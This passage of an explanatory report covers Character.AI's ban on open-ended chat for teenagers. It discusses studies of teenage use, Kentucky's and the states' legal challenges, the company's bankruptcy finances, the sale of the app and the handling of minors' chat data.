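*The Wall Street Journal* interviewed teenagers as their access was ending. "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots," a 13-year-old said, as quoted in Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. A third wrote on Reddit that they had cried for days, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Teenagers could still read their old chats, but the characters could no longer reply. We can't tell from these accounts how many teenagers found the ban this painful.

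Two academic studies from 2026 describe in more detail how young people had been using chatbots, but neither measures the effect of the ban.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, Blake and colleagues studied the app's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. This was well before the ban, just as the company was introducing the teen model. Of 4,172 people who had posted introductions, 50% said they were 13 to 17, 17% said they were adults, and 33% gave no age. Teenagers therefore made up about three in four of those who gave an age. This doesn't contradict Anand's figure of under 10% for the whole app, because people who join a fan server are unusually keen users and their ages were self-declared.

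The researchers then analysed 148 posts by under-18s in detail. Teenagers described writing stories with several characters at once, testing what the filters would allow, and looking for comfort. One 14-year-old did all three, using characters for role-play, venting and creating "chaos". Some said role-play had improved their writing or given them ideas for stories they published elsewhere. The sample is small and comes from enthusiasts, so it shows the range of uses better than it shows how common each one was.

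This makes the features that teenagers kept look less generous. At least 59% of the under-18s in the introductions had created a character, and they could still do so after the ban. But much of the creative play in the study consisted of improvising a scene with the character, which the ban removed. Stories preserved some of the plot-making but much less of the improvisation. Teenagers who used the app mainly to write may have lost a lot and gained little safety. The company had no simple way to exempt them, because the same teenager could write fiction one evening and ask for comfort the next.

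The other study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), covered companion chatbots on many platforms. It analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as teenagers' were correctly labelled, but it missed 26% of the teenagers' posts. Character.AI's age model used different data, but it could also mistake adults for teenagers and teenagers for adults.

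The researchers searched for terms linked to attachment, distress and overuse, so their sample can't show how common these problems are among teenagers. The posts also may not describe life after Character.AI's ban. But the study helps explain the grief the ban caused. Users wrote of guilt, obligation and loss when a chatbot changed or became unavailable, although they knew it was artificial. If knowing that a character is AI doesn't prevent attachment, a disclaimer under the chat was unlikely to prevent it.

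Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companies let departing users take their data and give them technical and emotional support. Character.AI's teenage users could still read their old conversations, but for most of them the emotional support amounted to a few weeks' notice and a list of places to look for help.

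## How the ban has held up, and what the bankruptcy means for it

The company ended teenagers' open-ended chat at different times in different countries. Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* dates the start of the US ban to 25 November 2025, which fits PiunikaWeb's report that only US accounts were getting the age assurance prompt that day. Australia's regulator, eSafety, reported that the company introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026, after eSafety had demanded information from it, and that it had removed chat from its under-18 version. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Colin Adams, the chief executive who took the company into bankruptcy, told the court that restricting and then ending minors' access took several months from October 2025.

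The delay mattered most for teenagers who had registered as adults. In Australia, the only barrier to the adult version was a typed birthdate or an app store rating until the age checks arrived. Teenagers who had given their true age were easier to cut off, though eSafety did not give a date for the cutoff.

### Kentucky's case against the ban

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its two founders on 8 January 2026, about six weeks after the US deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. The families had sued over harm to their own children, but Kentucky is suing on behalf of its residents under consumer-protection and privacy laws. It can therefore challenge the app's current design without proving that the app caused a particular death.

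Kentucky argued that the company had removed one feature and left other harmful ones in place. It singled out Stories, where it alleged that under-18s could set up scenes depicting "explicit and romantic relationships and violence". It also alleged that the ban applied only to users who reported being under 18, and that children could still easily get into open-ended chat despite the company's age assurance. It further alleged that the app's age verification was ineffective at keeping out children under 13, that its content filtering was inadequate, and that it lacked parental controls.

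Some of these criticisms are overstated. The company designed its age model to find minors who had given an adult birthdate, so the ban was meant to cover more than those who admitted their age. The complaint about parental controls is more accurate, since Parental Insights showed parents how their teenager used the service but did not let them restrict that use.

The ban's stated purpose was to address the effects of long, open-ended conversation, which Stories largely avoids. But a guided plot can still contain sex or violence if the filters don't block it. If Kentucky is right about what appears in Stories, the company may have dealt with the effects of long conversation without solving the older problem of filtering content.

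The company has publicly defended its record mainly by pointing to how far it went voluntarily. When it announced the ban, it called its steps "more conservative than our peers" in many respects, Giella reported. Earlier in 2026 it outlined measures to help users who express suicidal thoughts find support, strengthen its monitoring of conversations and let users block one another. None of this addresses Kentucky's claim that children can still easily reach open-ended chat.

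That is a factual claim, and a paragraph in a complaint does not test it. The age model classifies accounts partly by how people use them, so testers would have to behave like teenagers for weeks and then count how many of their accounts the company had moved to the under-18 version. A reporter who starts a chat on the first evening has shown that the sign-up page is weak, but not how long a real teenager would go unnoticed. The company could answer much of the question by publishing how many accounts with adult birthdates its model had moved, and how many of those turned out to belong to adults.

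### The states' notice

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice in the Delaware case (number 26-11603, docket entry 33) setting out the problems they wanted any sale to address. Several of the states had begun investigating the company after Garcia's lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny, they told the court they had tried to agree terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it filed. The ban therefore never became part of a binding settlement with them.

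The states objected that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and that users can circumvent it. The first objection applies to any age limit, and its importance depends on how many minors the age model misses. Anand had conceded the second when he announced the ban. Both are good reasons to measure and improve the ban, but they don't show that it is worthless, because a ban that half of all teenagers got around would still keep the other half out of open-ended chat.

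Like Kentucky, the states complained that the ban doesn't cover Stories. Their remaining objection was that the ban is voluntary and "could be rolled back at any time", including by a buyer.

The company adopted the ban before any law required it to. Its managers in October 2025 deserve credit for that, but their decision is little evidence of what the next owner will do. The management has also changed. According to Adams's declaration, Disney hired the company's previous chief executive, whom the declaration does not name, before the bankruptcy filing.

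The states wanted a buyer to accept conditions that included:

- age checks that go beyond the birthdate a user types in;
- limits on open-ended chat for minors;
- taking down characters that pose as doctors, lawyers or therapists;
- crisis safeguards;
- a privacy programme, with advertising opt-outs that carry over from one device to another;
- no use of chats to train models beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to;
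- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale;
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

### Why the company ran out of money

Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Adams explains in a declaration how the company came to file. Most of the figures below are taken secondhand from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), and the 2026 costs are monthly averages calculated from eight-month totals.

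| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | About $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Revenue, August 2026 (the peak) | $5.3 million |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

The company had cut its computing bill roughly in half, partly by adapting openly available models instead of developing its own, but it still spent more on computing than it earned in its best month. With salaries included, it would have lost about $4 million that month before legal costs. This supports the company's account, summarised in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them.

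Lawsuits and regulators may have done more damage indirectly. The company was losing money every month and needed investors, but Rijo reports that the legal and regulatory trouble scared them away. In a court application, the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

That explanation does not mention the ban, and the user figures don't show that the ban caused the company's decline. Anand put monthly users at about 20 million in October 2025, and Adams gave a figure of about 12 million a year later. Rijo notes that Adams did not say whether his figure came from before or after the change. Fewer than 2 million of Anand's 20 million had declared themselves minors, so even if all of them left, most of the drop would need another explanation. Minors registered as adults could account for some of it. Advertising revenue rose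 from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, but the figures don't show whether it would have risen more if teenagers had still been chatting.

### The sale

The company split its assets into two lots. Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company remove Disney characters from the app, alleging that some chatbots were "sexually exploitive". The licence does not include running the app, so it should have no direct effect on the ban.

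The other lot was the app, with its brand, AI models and user records. On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm set up the day before with anonymous owners, as the opening bidder at $10 million. On 23 November a coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the bidder and the proposed terms (the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026)). That week the judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

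Smirks and Pangs won the auction. The company announced the result on 2 December and valued the bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence at the original $20 million. Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close both deals around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app.

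### What a new owner could do to the ban

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the states' nine conditions in the standard contract that the company offered bidders in early November. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November addressed age assurance and minors only through the company's statements about its own conduct, which lapse once the sale closes. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after that (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

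That contract also requires a court order that imposes no obligations on the buyer without its agreement. If the judge added the states' conditions against the buyer's wishes, the buyer might be able to withdraw, so the judge would have to weigh stronger protections against the risk of losing the sale. The final terms may differ, because the price has risen a great deal since November. The company now describes the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the app. This is somewhat reassuring, but the buyer could abandon a commitment described in a press release much more easily than a term in a court order.

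An open reversal of the ban seems unlikely while 42 attorneys general are watching. A new owner could more plausibly keep the ban but raise the age model's threshold, which would let more teenagers through and would be hard for outsiders to notice.

Existing laws would only partly prevent this. California's SB 243 would apply to a new owner, but it lets minors chat. Australia's codes require companion chatbots either to stop generating material such as sexually explicit content or to use appropriate age assurance. Breaching a direction to comply carries a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but the codes don't require a ban on open-ended chat either. The GUARD Act would require one if it became law.

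### What happens to teenagers' old chats

Teenagers kept access to their old conversations after the ban, so the company still holds them. The attorneys general warned that these records include talk of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, linked to profiles, IP addresses and risk scores the company gave to flagged users. The buyer could pass the data on under the terms they challenged, without having to honour deletion requests. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude children's chats from any sale.

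The company appears to have conceded much of that point. In its 2 December announcement, it said that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs. It also denied that the deal was a sale to a data buyer, saying that adults' chats would move with the app so that adults could keep using it.

Despite this promise, the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age model missed them, their chats would be transferred along with the adults'. The states had warned about this kind of misclassification in October.

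The announcement refers to "under-18 users", which does not clearly cover what today's adults wrote as children. Someone who confided in a character at 16 in 2024 is now 18 and may have an ordinary adult account. A rule based on the user's age when they wrote each message would protect them better, although it would still depend on an accurate birthdate.

The announcement also doesn't explain what will happen to the accounts that stay behind. Deleting them would protect privacy but erase old chats that some teenagers valued, while keeping them would leave a bankrupt company in charge of very sensitive records. Users can already delete their accounts or export their data, as the company pointed out in *An Update on Character.ai*, but teenagers who don't know about the sale have no reason to do so.

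The legal argument over adults' data is less one-sided than the states' statements suggest. The states quote the privacy policy as saying "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny argues that the policy still allows the company to transfer data. This matters, it argues, because a court-appointed privacy ombudsman, a bankruptcy safeguard, applies only where a company has promised not to transfer data. The states had reserved the right to ask for an ombudsman.

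### Binding duties or voluntary steps

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants binding duties instead of voluntary steps. The sale is good evidence for its view, because the company could promise to keep teenagers out of open-ended chat while it ran the app but could not promise that a buyer would do the same. The states are now trying to get similar protections through a bankruptcy court, whose main job is selling assets and paying creditors.

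The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues against age verification and blanket bans. Character.AI's experience also offers some support for this view. Age checks can require many adults to prove who they are, and the ban took improvised storytelling away from teenagers who may have been using it harmlessly.

These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a law can impose binding duties without a ban. It could require every companion app, regardless of its owner or its users' ages, to detect signs of crisis, submit to independent tests and publish its error rates. Such a law would have helped with the failures that testers found in the pop-up and the teen model. It would not help much if long, emotionally intense conversations harm teenagers even when every reply is acceptable, which was the company's stated reason for the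 ban. If that reason is right, the case for an age limit is much stronger, even if some teenagers get around it.
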